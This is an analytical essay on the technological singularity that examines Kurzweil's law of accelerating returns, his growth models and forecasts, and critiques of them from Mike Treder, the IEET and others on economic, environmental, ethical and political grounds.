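# Economic, Environmental, Ethical and Political Limits to the Technological Singularity

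## What the singularity thesis claims and what could slow it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so quickly that human life breaks with all earlier history. The singularity thesis is the claim that accelerating technology will cause such a break within decades. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045. Its critics include Mike Treder and others at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that favours powerful new technologies under democratic control. They argue that costs, scarce resources, politics and moral objections will make progress slower and more uneven than Kurzweil assumes.

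The term comes from *John von Neumann*, an obituary in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Later writers credit the phrase to von Neumann, though Ulam does not record which of the two men used it. They also leave out the preceding sentence, in which von Neumann worries that humanity's interests might change and "the present curiosities in science may cease", a concern close to the opposite of the singularity.

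In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for the singularity. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also reckoned that a machine of ordinary ability would not repay its cost, but that one costing twice as much might well be ultraintelligent. He thought such a machine would be worth far more to the world than the economist J. M. Keynes, whose value one estimate had put at £100 billion or more.

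Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, established "the Singularity" as the name of the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that had not ended by the close of 2026. The version most people now know is from Kurzweil (2005). *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it changes people's lives irreversibly.

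In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity passes every finite bound, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates will stay finite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept the 2045 date and called the word a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to comprehend. Pointing out that nothing real grows to infinity therefore does not refute his thesis. The philosopher Anders Sandberg complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that the name had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

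### Three claims under one name

Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and gathered the main ones into three groups. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted them in much the same way, and his account is the clearest guide to how they differ.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so that each period brings more change than the one before. Kurzweil argues for this claim and calls the principle behind it the law of accelerating returns. In its strong form, the claim is that the trends are smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

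The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which better minds build still better ones. It does not depend on a long history of acceleration, and it need not follow a smooth curve.

The *prediction horizon* is Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what beings cleverer than themselves will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the champion chess program Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play as well as it did.

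The mild forms of these claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong forms contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 is predicting events beyond the supposed horizon, and is also assuming that machines far faster than people will keep improving at the pace people set.

People still confuse the singularity with accelerating change. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had already arrived, but he described accelerating change: one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

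Economic, environmental, ethical and political limits bear mostly on the claim of accelerating change, because that claim covers whole societies, with their budgets, mines, courts and voters. An intelligence explosion might offer a way past these limits, since machines that did research could make up for a shortage of researchers and might find substitutes for scarce materials. How much they could bypass depends on what they improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves software, where delays are shortest, from loops that run through chip technology and chip production, where someone has to build new factories. An explosion in software alone would depend least on building permits and new capital.

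### The arithmetic of growth

One equation covers most of the growth patterns in this debate:

dW/dt = k·W^a

Here W is the level of technology, dW/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how strongly existing technology helps produce more. When a is below 1, technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. When a equals 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. When a is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes so much less time than the last that W would pass every finite level by a definite date.

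In the table W starts at 1 and k is 0.02 a year, so all three versions begin with growth of 2% a year.

| Year | a = 0.5 (slowing) | a = 1 (exponential) | a = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no value: passes every finite level by year 50 |

After 25 years the slowing curve and the exponential differ by about 5%, well within the error of any plausible measure of "technology". By year 100 they differ by nearly a factor of two, and the hyperbola went off the chart around year 50. A short record is therefore weak evidence of which curve a society is following.

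Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that shows how a could be above 1. A larger population contains more inventors, each of whom builds on existing technology, and better technology feeds a larger population. Technology therefore speeds its own growth in two ways, by giving each inventor more to build on and by increasing the number of inventors. But good ideas get harder to find, which lowers a. Economists write this as dW/dt = δ·L^λ·W^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, β is the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If the number of researchers is fixed, a is 1−β and growth slows.

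An intelligence explosion could raise the exponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models the case where AI does the research and W measures how efficiently that AI uses its computers. Every gain in W then also adds to the research workforce, and the exponent becomes 1+λ−β. With the illustrative values λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.3, which moves it from the left side of the table to the right.

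However, Ord does not think hyperbolic growth follows so easily, because each cycle of a feedback loop takes time. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because someone must still make the chips, the process reaches that floor before the four years are up. Computing speed then grows sixteenfold a year, which is very fast but only exponential. Making the chips is a bottleneck, a step that cannot be shortened any further and therefore limits the speed of the whole process.

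Double exponential growth, the pattern Kurzweil favours, lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its percentage rate rises exponentially, but W stays finite at every date. People who fit hyperbolas to history disagree about what the vertical part means. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) contrasts two readings. One is that the curve merely shows that such growth cannot last in a finite system; the other, popular among writers on "Big History", is that it signals a coming transition. World population offers a precedent. Researchers fitted it to a hyperbola that reached infinity at a finite date, but Sandberg reports that the actual numbers have diverged from the curve since 1970.

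The standard way to write a slowdown into the equation is to add a ceiling, K:

dW/dt = k·W·(1 − W/K)

While W is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As W approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. This produces the logistic curve, or S-curve. If W starts at 1, the ceiling K is 10 and k is 0.02, W reaches 1.55 after 25 years, compared with 1.65 under pure exponential growth. After 200 years it reaches 8.6, compared with 55.

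All this arithmetic assumes that W can be measured, but there is no agreed unit for it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Claims that technology "is exponential" often depend on a choice of scale that nobody has defended.

### Four kinds of limit

An *economic* limit concerns cost and return. For example, a family keeps its old gas boiler even though a better heating system is available, because the new one would take fifteen years to pay for itself.

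An *environmental* limit comes from energy, materials, land, water or climate. For example, buying a stronger pump does not put more water in a farmer's well.

*Ethical* limits arise when people refuse something because they think it wrong, even if it is legal and affordable. A couple may decline a genetic test on their embryos, and a doctor may abandon a trial because the volunteers did not understand what they were agreeing to.

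*Political* limits work through law and public decisions. For example, a phone company may have the money and equipment to build a new mast, but the town council can refuse permission.

Real obstacles tend to combine these kinds of limits. A carbon tax has an environmental purpose, comes from a political decision, and raises a factory owner's costs. The labels are still useful because different limits need different solutions. Cheaper production can overcome the boiler problem but doesn't help the couple.

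### Delay or ceiling, prediction or demand

Critics of the singularity often show only that a level of technology would be delayed, but conclude that there is a ceiling that keeps it from ever being reached.

The length of a delay depends on the rate of growth it interrupts. Suppose some obstacle makes a device ten times as expensive as its designers hoped. The setback lasts less than seven years if the cost of such devices halves every two years, but more than a century if it falls by 2% a year. An obstacle that weakens growth itself does more harm. In the table's terms, a tenfold rise in technology takes 115 years when a is 1 and 216 years when a is 0.5.

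The singularity thesis predicts that the break will come "within decades", so a delay of a hundred years would refute it even if technology eventually reached every level Kurzweil describes. A ceiling on machine intelligence might be high enough to leave the thesis intact. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of training data and of intelligence itself, and some of these may lie far above anything people can do. Vinge imagined a low ceiling, with performance levelling off in the early 2000s if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware. The world would then get a golden age that was also "an end of progress".

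The other distinction is between predicting that progress will slow and demanding that someone slow it. Evidence about mineral reserves or research budgets bears on the prediction but cannot show whether slower progress would be better. Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* describes a limit that bears only on the demand. He wrote that industrial society was running out of the geographical and political room that had kept its growth safe, though technological progress itself had met no barrier. He saw little use in suppressing particular inventions, arguing that the sciences and technologies were so intertwined that in the long run only ending all technological progress would work.

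Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought that the machines might destroy humanity but that trying to forbid them was futile, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Ord, writing with the present AI industry in mind, lists restrictions that governments or companies could impose on self-improving AI, including monthly speed limits on gains in capability, enforced pauses and bans on certain methods. If any of these took effect, forecasters would have to count it as a political limit, along with the cost of chips, but Vinge's argument implies that none will.

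## Kurzweil's case that obstacles do not stop the trend

Kurzweil accepts that technology meets obstacles, but he claims that it has always accelerated despite them because only a worldwide dictatorship could stop the forces behind it. He gives his reasons in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

### From better tools to faster growth

Kurzweil begins by arguing that people use the best tools of one period to create those of the next, as when engineers design a new computer on an old one. Better tools make the next round of invention quicker.

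Kurzweil argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the percentage rate of growth also rises. He concludes that growth is double exponential rather than simply exponential.

Kurzweil also has to explain how growth can continue when no method improves forever. He calls a basic method a paradigm and agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve. But he argues that when one nears its ceiling, inventors switch to another, so growth continues across the series. Critics often cite the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran out. Kurzweil replies that invention draws on different resources: the growing stock of tools, human ingenuity and ever-changing markets.

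Kurzweil thinks competition keeps the process going. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version outsold the one before. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and the company could not give away the version before that. The three competitors that survived stayed close in quality, while firms that fell behind went out of business. He concludes that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop such progress. The example is good evidence that firms must keep trying to improve their products, but not that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last.

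### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil's main example is the price of computing. He collected 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and worked out how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy in each case, after adjusting for inflation. They belong to five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, like those that counted the 1890 US census
- machines built from relays (electrical switches), which British codebreakers had in the Second World War
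- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
- separate transistors, as in the machines behind the first space launches
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, from about 1958

Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil's curve starts much earlier. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000.

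Randy Isaac, an IBM scientist, had suggested that Moore's law was just a set of goals that the industry adopted and then met. The longer record is a reasonable answer. As Kurzweil pointed out in his 2024 TED talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, nobody knew about the curve for its first forty years, so nobody could have been using it as a target.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. *The Singularity Is Near* argues that a successor should arrive in time because interest in alternatives and pressure to find one both grow when engineers see a limit coming. This mechanism is real, and computing had already changed paradigm four times. But four successes in one industry are a small sample, and a strong incentive to find a replacement does not guarantee that a workable one exists.

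Kurzweil has also narrowed the scope of the law. In 2001 he wrote that it applied to all of technology. By 2005 critics had objected that huge investments in existing energy and transport systems block new ones, a problem known as lock-in. He replied that it is "specifically information processes" that grow exponentially, though he expected nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to transform energy and transport too. In his 2024 book he applies the law only to information technologies. This version is easier to defend, but the singularity thesis is about human life as a whole, so it still requires the gains in computing to spread into medicine, energy and industry.

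### What happens if spending stops growing

The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, and the solution is exponential growth:

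W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂·t)

To explain why the doubling time had shortened, Kurzweil adds N, the total amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially as well. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V:

N = c₃·e^(c₄·t)

dW/dt = c₂·N·V

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄·t)]

This is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. The final formula in the 2001 essay contains a slip. It has the form (b^(c·t))^(d·t), which simplifies to b^(c·d·t²), so the percentage growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. Kurzweil set up the equation correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

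The table shows how much the results depend on N. In every column, computing speed starts at 1 and initially doubles every two years, and only the path of spending differs.

| Year | Spending doubles every 10 years | Spending doubles by year 10, then stays level | Spending stays level throughout | Spending halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 148 | 148 | 32 | 12 |
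| 20 | 3.3 million | 152,000 | 1,024 | 43 |
| 30 | 1.6 million billion | 156 million | 32,768 | 79 |

If spending levels off, progress is delayed but continues as ordinary exponential growth at whatever rate it had reached. Computing reaches 1.6 million billion in year 30 if spending keeps doubling, in year 53 if spending levels off after a decade, and in year 101 if spending never grows. Speed has a ceiling only if spending shrinks. If spending halves every ten years, speed never rises above about 148 times its starting level.

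Economic and political limits therefore enter the model mainly through N. Poor returns for investors or a government ban on a line of research would hold spending down. Kurzweil expects N to keep growing because better technology enlarges the economy, which can then pay for more computing. In 2001 he cited the growth of high-tech venture capital from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. That growth came during the dot-com boom, and venture investment collapsed soon afterwards.

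Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity also depends on spending. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that he combined the computing power that $1,000 would buy with rising total annual spending on computation.

The 2005 appendix also models double exponential growth without any rise in spending. Kurzweil suggests that if knowledge works like a network, in which each addition gains value from its links to the rest, its growth follows the equation dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which has a double exponential solution. His main reason for including the W·ln W term is that it fits the trend he had already found, so the term provides no independent support for that trend. He also considers hyperbolic growth but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

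A less visible weakness of the model is its assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people have already discovered. Kurzweil sets a to 1 in the general growth equation dW/dt = k·W^a, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He calls this assumption conservative because independent improvements multiply one another's effects. For example, a better type of circuit and a faster algorithm together do more than the sum of the two. That is true, but it concerns the value of improvements people have already found, not the difficulty of finding the next one.

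Kurzweil's later figures show no further acceleration. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines implies that speed per dollar should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but he reports in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that it rose about 11,200-fold, doubling every sixteen months. That is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. He now describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to simple exponential growth.

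The difference affects how long an obstacle would delay the trend. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that structures inside brain cells perform quantum computing, which would make the brain much harder for machines to match. Kurzweil doubted it, but calculated how much longer machines would take if the brain were more complex than he thought. If it were a thousand times more complex, they would catch up only about 9 years later. A factor of a million would delay them by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 24. With a constant doubling time of sixteen months, these delays would be 13, 27 and 40 years. Even 40 years is short for a billionfold error, which is why Kurzweil finds it hard to take objections about cost or difficulty seriously, but it would move a singularity from 2045 to 2085.

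### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. It rests on his claim that the overall pace of technical change doubles every ten years. He bases that claim partly on charts of historical milestones, but other writers dispute those charts.

If the pace of progress doubles every decade, it is twice the pace of 2000 by 2010, four times by 2020, and 1,024 times by 2100. Counting each decade at the pace it ends with gives 20 + 40 + 80 + ... + 10,240, a total of 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 pace. The same method gives Kurzweil's claim that the first hundred years' worth of progress will take 25 calendar years. This method is generous. If the pace rises smoothly within each decade, the century's total is about 14,800 years and the first hundred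 years' worth takes 30 calendar years. Kurzweil also thinks the doubling time is itself shrinking, which would push the totals back up.

The historian Michael Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. He accepts for the sake of argument that all the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of 2000. He then follows Kurzweil's claim that the process doubles again in fourteen years and again in seven, and keeps halving the interval. After fifteen rounds, some 27 years into the future, a twentieth century's worth of change takes about eight hours.

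But a pace that doubles every decade does not produce Bess's series. The two look alike for the first couple of steps and then separate. Here each step is an amount of progress equal to the whole twentieth century:

| Step | Bess's series | Pace doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| 2 | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 5 | 10 months | 2.8 years |
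| 15 | 8 hours | 11 months |

Bess's steps add up to less than 28 years no matter how many there are, so his series describes hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. On Kurzweil's own assumption, the fifteenth step ends in about 2044. Bess still has reason to be incredulous, because people would then be living through the equivalent of the twentieth century, from the first aeroplanes to the World Wide Web, every eleven months.

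Bess also argues, without relying on the series, that every exponential process in the real world ends as a nuclear chain reaction does, by using up its fuel or blowing it apart. In that reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and the number doubles repeatedly within a fraction of a second. Kurzweil agrees that a single paradigm runs out of fuel, but relies on the next one to supply more. His theory gives much less reason to dismiss the possibility that fast growth destroys the conditions it needs.

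### Regulation and public opposition

A blogger extended one of Kurzweil's charts and found that the singularity should already have happened. In an email that Washington Monthly published in *The Singularity* (2005), Kurzweil replied that the blogger had used the wrong kind of chart. He said that an exponential trend over time can be extended, provided that someone has analysed the technology and shown that its growth will not level off. This is a good rule for judging his own replies to critics. They have to give a reason why growth will continue, rather than just cite the curve again.

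Kurzweil's main reply on regulation fails this test. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on his trends, which took place under extensive regulation. But his longest curve measures the price of computing, which governments have regulated far more lightly than medicine or nuclear power. And no one can tell from a curve how fast progress would have been without the rules. In *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), a libertarian writing on the longevity blog Fight Aging! was also "not sold on this idea".

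Kurzweil's argument is stronger when he explains how researchers get around restrictions. When the US government limited its funding for embryonic stem cell research, other scientists made quick progress in turning skin cells into different types of cell, and California approved $3 billion for the embryonic research itself. Internet calls were also bypassing many telephone regulations. These cases support his comparison of regulations to stones in a stream, which progress rushes around. The comparison works when there is another route, or another jurisdiction with looser rules, but it works less well for a requirement that every route must meet, such as proof of safety. Kurzweil conceded in a Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that the wish to avoid any accidents was one reason for the delay in self-driving cars.

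Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, warned that most Americans would not accept an elite uploading itself into cyberspace. Kurzweil replied that these technologies would not stay limited to an elite, because information technologies start out expensive and poor and end up good and almost free. He estimated that moving from the early, expensive stage to general use took about ten years, and expected this to shrink to two or three years within two decades. His argument assumes that brain implants will become cheap in the way mobile phones did. He added that people with enhanced intelligence would predictably win any debate over enhancement, since they "will be far better debaters". But a public that objected would hold that debate before the enhancements went on sale.

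Other critics wanted people to give up certain technologies, which is known as relinquishment. Kurzweil answered them at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said that relinquishment would deprive people of great benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that it would drive research underground. The loss of benefits is a reason not to want a ban, but it is not evidence that voters will refuse one. The points about enforcement and secrecy are predictions that carry weight against a ban on a whole field, but they have little bearing on slow approvals, taxes or limits on particular uses. The magazine's reporter complained that most of the talk came from the 2005 book and that Kurzweil was answering common misconceptions and avoiding his smartest critics.

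Kurzweil supports some restrictions. In 2001 he endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. His 2005 book names Mike Treder among the people who had pointed out that manufacturers could design nanotechnology with safeguards against such copying. So Kurzweil and Treder both accept that political decisions can shape what people build, but they disagree about how much those decisions and other obstacles will slow the overall trend.

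### Energy and materials

Kurzweil comes closest to meeting his own test when he discusses physical resources. He estimates how much computation matter and energy could support in principle. A one-kilogram computer that runs cool could perform about 10^42 calculations per second, roughly 10^16 times his estimate for all human brains combined. It would use reversible logic, which recycles most of the energy of each calculation instead of releasing it as heat. He estimates that the whole solar system could support at least 10^70 calculations per second. He agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but he calls these limits "not very limiting".

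That is a strong argument against a low physical ceiling, but it leaves open how much approaching the ceiling would cost and how long it would take. Most of the economic and environmental objections to Kurzweil's timetable concern the next few decades, when people will need the kinds of power stations and chip factories they already know how to build.

His answers about that period are weaker. He told Science Friday that the energy from solar and wind was doubling every four years and would meet all energy needs in about ten. Ten years is two and a half doublings, which would multiply output by 5.7. Even if total demand stayed flat, solar and wind would have needed to supply about 18% of all energy at the start, well above their actual share. Sunlight is plentiful, about 10,000 times what people need by his estimate, but its abundance does not determine how fast people can build panels, storage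 and power lines.

When the interviewer asked whether there would be enough raw materials for chips, Kurzweil replied that the process had "gone on for 81 years" and that "we find the materials". Here he argued that the trend would continue because it had continued so far. His only other support was a repeated point that the ultimate limits were far off.

Kurzweil is similarly confident in his 2024 book, predicting that cheap energy and robots will make goods so easy to copy that fighting over them will seem as silly as fighting over a PDF. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review in The New Republic, objected that powering the approach to the singularity would require huge deployments, within a decade or so, of technologies that do not yet exist. It also found that the book rarely returned to his debates with critics and paid little attention to how governments and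 companies might use these technologies to entrench their power.

### Depressions and wars

Kurzweil's most striking evidence is that his curve stayed steady through wars and economic crises. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the computing power a dollar buys had grown a trillionfold in a century, with no visible effect from the Great Depression, the two world wars or the Cold War. The 2005 appendix similarly claims that the economy as a whole "snaps back" after each recession to where it would have been anyway. These observations are real, and they count against the view that one bad decade would end technological progress.

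Kurzweil's charts are less informative about delays. On a logarithmic chart that covers a trillionfold rise, halving performance moves a point by only 2.5% of the chart's height. Forty-nine machines plotted over a century average about one every two years, so a pause of a few years could easily go unnoticed. The updated chart in the 2024 book plots the best price-performance anyone had achieved, not how widely computers were adopted, so it would not show a slump that kept most firms from buying new ones.

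The wars are also a poor test of what happens when resources become scarce. Kurzweil's list of machines includes one built for wartime codebreaking and others used for the first space launches, which were part of the Cold War. In both cases, governments spent heavily on computing because of the conflict, which raised N, the term for spending on computation in his model.

Kurzweil extends the argument to catastrophes in general, writing that complexity on Earth has increased smoothly through asteroid impacts and major wars. But he reports that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between 33 and 50 percent. Bess cites the same crisis as a reason to think that humanity has no fixed destiny. If Kennedy's estimate was roughly right, the trend continued past 1962 partly by luck, and its smoothness is a poor guide to how likely an interruption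 was.

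## Mike Treder and the debate at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Mike Treder, a self-described transhumanist, criticised Kurzweil's timetable. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, and according to the biography in IEET's *Opening Remarks* (2010), Treder ran it for six years. He later became managing director of the IEET.

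The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004. It calls its outlook technoprogressive. IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* explains this as the view that new technologies can free and empower people if democratic governments regulate them openly for safety and then make them available to everyone. The institute's fellows disagree about much else, and WordDisk's *Journal of Evolution and Technology* notes that some don't consider themselves transhumanists.

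IEET had aired doubts about accelerating technological change before Treder wrote about them. Its *Future Hype* summarises a 2006 interview on Hughes's radio programme with Bob Seidensticker, who denied that technological change is exponential or that people invent and adopt products faster than they used to. But this was a minority view. Looking back over twenty years in *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, the institute recalled that it had "generally accepted that the future would accelerate" while trying to resist "millennialist fever dreams". Treder also disliked such millennialism, but he had much less faith in acceleration.

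### Why Treder expected slow progress

In *Why Slow Matters* (June 2010), Treder argued that fiction and popular futurism had taught people to overrate the speed of change. Authors have known since the nineteenth century that readers like a startling future they could live to see. Treder considered two works especially influential. Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) showed a space station like a large hotel and busy outposts on the Moon. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) predicted that by 2000 the pace of change would leave ordinary people in "shattering stress and disorientation". Treder put Vinge in the same tradition and read his 1993 article as setting a deadline of 2023, though Vinge's own outer limit was 2030.

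Dale Carrico had found the same habit in a 1929 book by the car maker Henry Ford. On his blog, Amor Mundi (2007), he quoted the book and pointed out how easily Ford moved from predicting that something would happen "soon" to promising that it would surely happen eventually, a shift that makes a forecast almost impossible to refute.

Treder is right that an author who expects the next thirty years to be fairly ordinary will struggle to sell a book about them, so the forecasts that reach the public tend towards rapid change. This is a good reason to discount popular predictions as a group, but a much weaker reason to doubt Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing, which comes from records of machines that people built. To rebut Kurzweil's argument from that curve, Treder needed to show either that computing would soon stop getting cheaper or that cheaper computing would not bring the other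 changes Kurzweil expects, but he shows neither.

His examples are also all overestimates of progress, but people have underestimated it too. In a 2014 interview, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, imagined going back twenty years and telling people about a pocket device with a free encyclopaedia, live share prices and street maps of most of the world's cities. Kelly thought they would have called him insane, partly because nobody could have seen how to pay for it all. Progress can therefore look slow or fast depending on whether the examples are space stations or phones.

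Treder's boldest claim is that the space station and Moon outposts of *2001* "almost certainly could not have happened", however much money and effort people had put into them. If so, the limit was technological. But he gives no argument for this, and an obvious alternative explanation is that the United States cut its spending on space once it had won the race to the Moon. In that case the limits were economic and political, and a government willing to pay might have got much further.

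He also predicts that problems nobody has thought of will interrupt progress, and that Kurzweil's double exponential acceleration "can and will get sidetracked". He doesn't estimate for how long, which is a serious gap, because the interruptions would have to be very large to delay the singularity by much. Suppose that each one stops all progress, which then resumes at its old speed. In 2010 Kurzweil's singularity was 35 years away. If interruptions stopped progress for one year in every five, it would arrive in about 2054 instead of 2045. To delay it past 2100, they would have to stop progress more than 60% of the time.

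An engineer who commented on one of Treder's earlier essays made a related argument. He expected an exponential trend overall, but thought "roadblocks, false starts, backsteps" would make growth about halfway between linear and exponential. That doesn't quite follow, because if roadblocks take up a steady share of the time, growth is slower but still exponential. Growth falls below an exponential only if the roadblocks become more frequent, or harder to clear, as technology advances. Treder's list of mounting environmental problems could be the start of an argument that they will, but he doesn't develop it.

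Treder gave a talk titled "Are we in the future yet?" at the transhumanist conference TransVision 2010. The abstract, in *TransVision 2010 Presentation by Mike Treder*, notes that many optimistic forecasts from the 1970s to the 1990s had proved wrong and that unforeseen events had mattered a great deal. He concluded that people should spend less effort on predicting and more on preparing for the unexpected. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement in *Why Slow Matters* that transformative technologies are "not going to arrive any time soon", since surprises can also make them arrive sooner.

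### Does the moral argument need the forecast?

*Why Slow Matters* is mainly about what people should do. Treder draws four practical conclusions from slow progress:

- Poverty, hunger, disease and global warming will not disappear within two decades, so anyone who wants to reduce them has to start now, with the technology that exists.
- The people alive today are not the last generation, and later ones may ask why they sat and waited.
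- Other problems will get worse before any miraculous technology arrives. He names climate change, environmental refugees, shortages of water and soil, and peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall.
- Politics will continue. Left, right and centre will go on disagreeing, and Treder thinks they should.

He quotes Jamais Cascio, a futurist and IEET fellow, who considers politics part of any healthy society because people with different goals have to go on living together.

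Treder presents all of this as following from his forecast. He writes that a slow and winding road ahead changes "what we ought to be doing now". Yet he had reached much the same moral position eleven months earlier without assuming that progress would be slow. In July 2009, he wrote in *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) that it was reasonable to expect "some sort of intelligence-driven discontinuity", probably before the end of the century. He also insisted that relieving suffering today was "every bit as important" as pursuing the promise of future technology.

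The computer scientist Scott Aaronson separated the two claims more carefully. In *The Singularity Is Far*, written after he read Kurzweil's 2005 book, he allowed that people might have superintelligent machines and uploaded minds a century from now, but thought this less likely than his fellow nerds did. He added that such possibilities do not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change, a point that does not depend on his estimate of the odds.

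The moral argument depends more on the forecast when the work takes longer to produce benefits. A meal helps a hungry child this week, and a singularity in 2045 would come far too late to replace it. But an investment that takes decades to repay its cost could lose money if the singularity came first. For example, a city considering a sea wall in 2010 might expect it to cost $50 million and prevent $1 million of flood damage a year for a century, or $100 million in total, leaving interest aside. If some new technology made the wall unnecessary in 2045, it would have prevented only $35 million of damage, $15 million less than it cost.

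But the city doesn't know whether that will happen. On these figures, the wall is worth building unless the chance that it becomes unnecessary in 2045 is higher than about 77%. Most of Treder's practical advice therefore requires only reasonable doubt about Kurzweil's date, which is much easier to defend than the claim that progress would be slow.

A slow future does not automatically call for urgency either. *The Future Is Not Accelerating* starts from nearly the same forecast as Treder but presents it as good news, because people have "a lot more time" to sort themselves out and possibly save the world. Treder's urgency comes from a separate forecast about the world's problems. If the climate and the soil are deteriorating regardless of how fast technology advances, slow technology leaves people with less help and no extra time.

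One commenter on *Singing the Singularity* gave present suffering as a reason for haste. The commenter wrote that life is so bad for many people that they have little to lose, and that some of them would set off a singularity even if it were "75% likely to kill everyone". This is an extreme position, and most desperate people would presumably prefer food and safety to a three-in-four chance of death. The commenter concluded that the only protection was to make sure such people had something to lose. That supports Treder's priorities for a different reason, since relieving poverty would help keep dangerous technology out of desperate people's hands.

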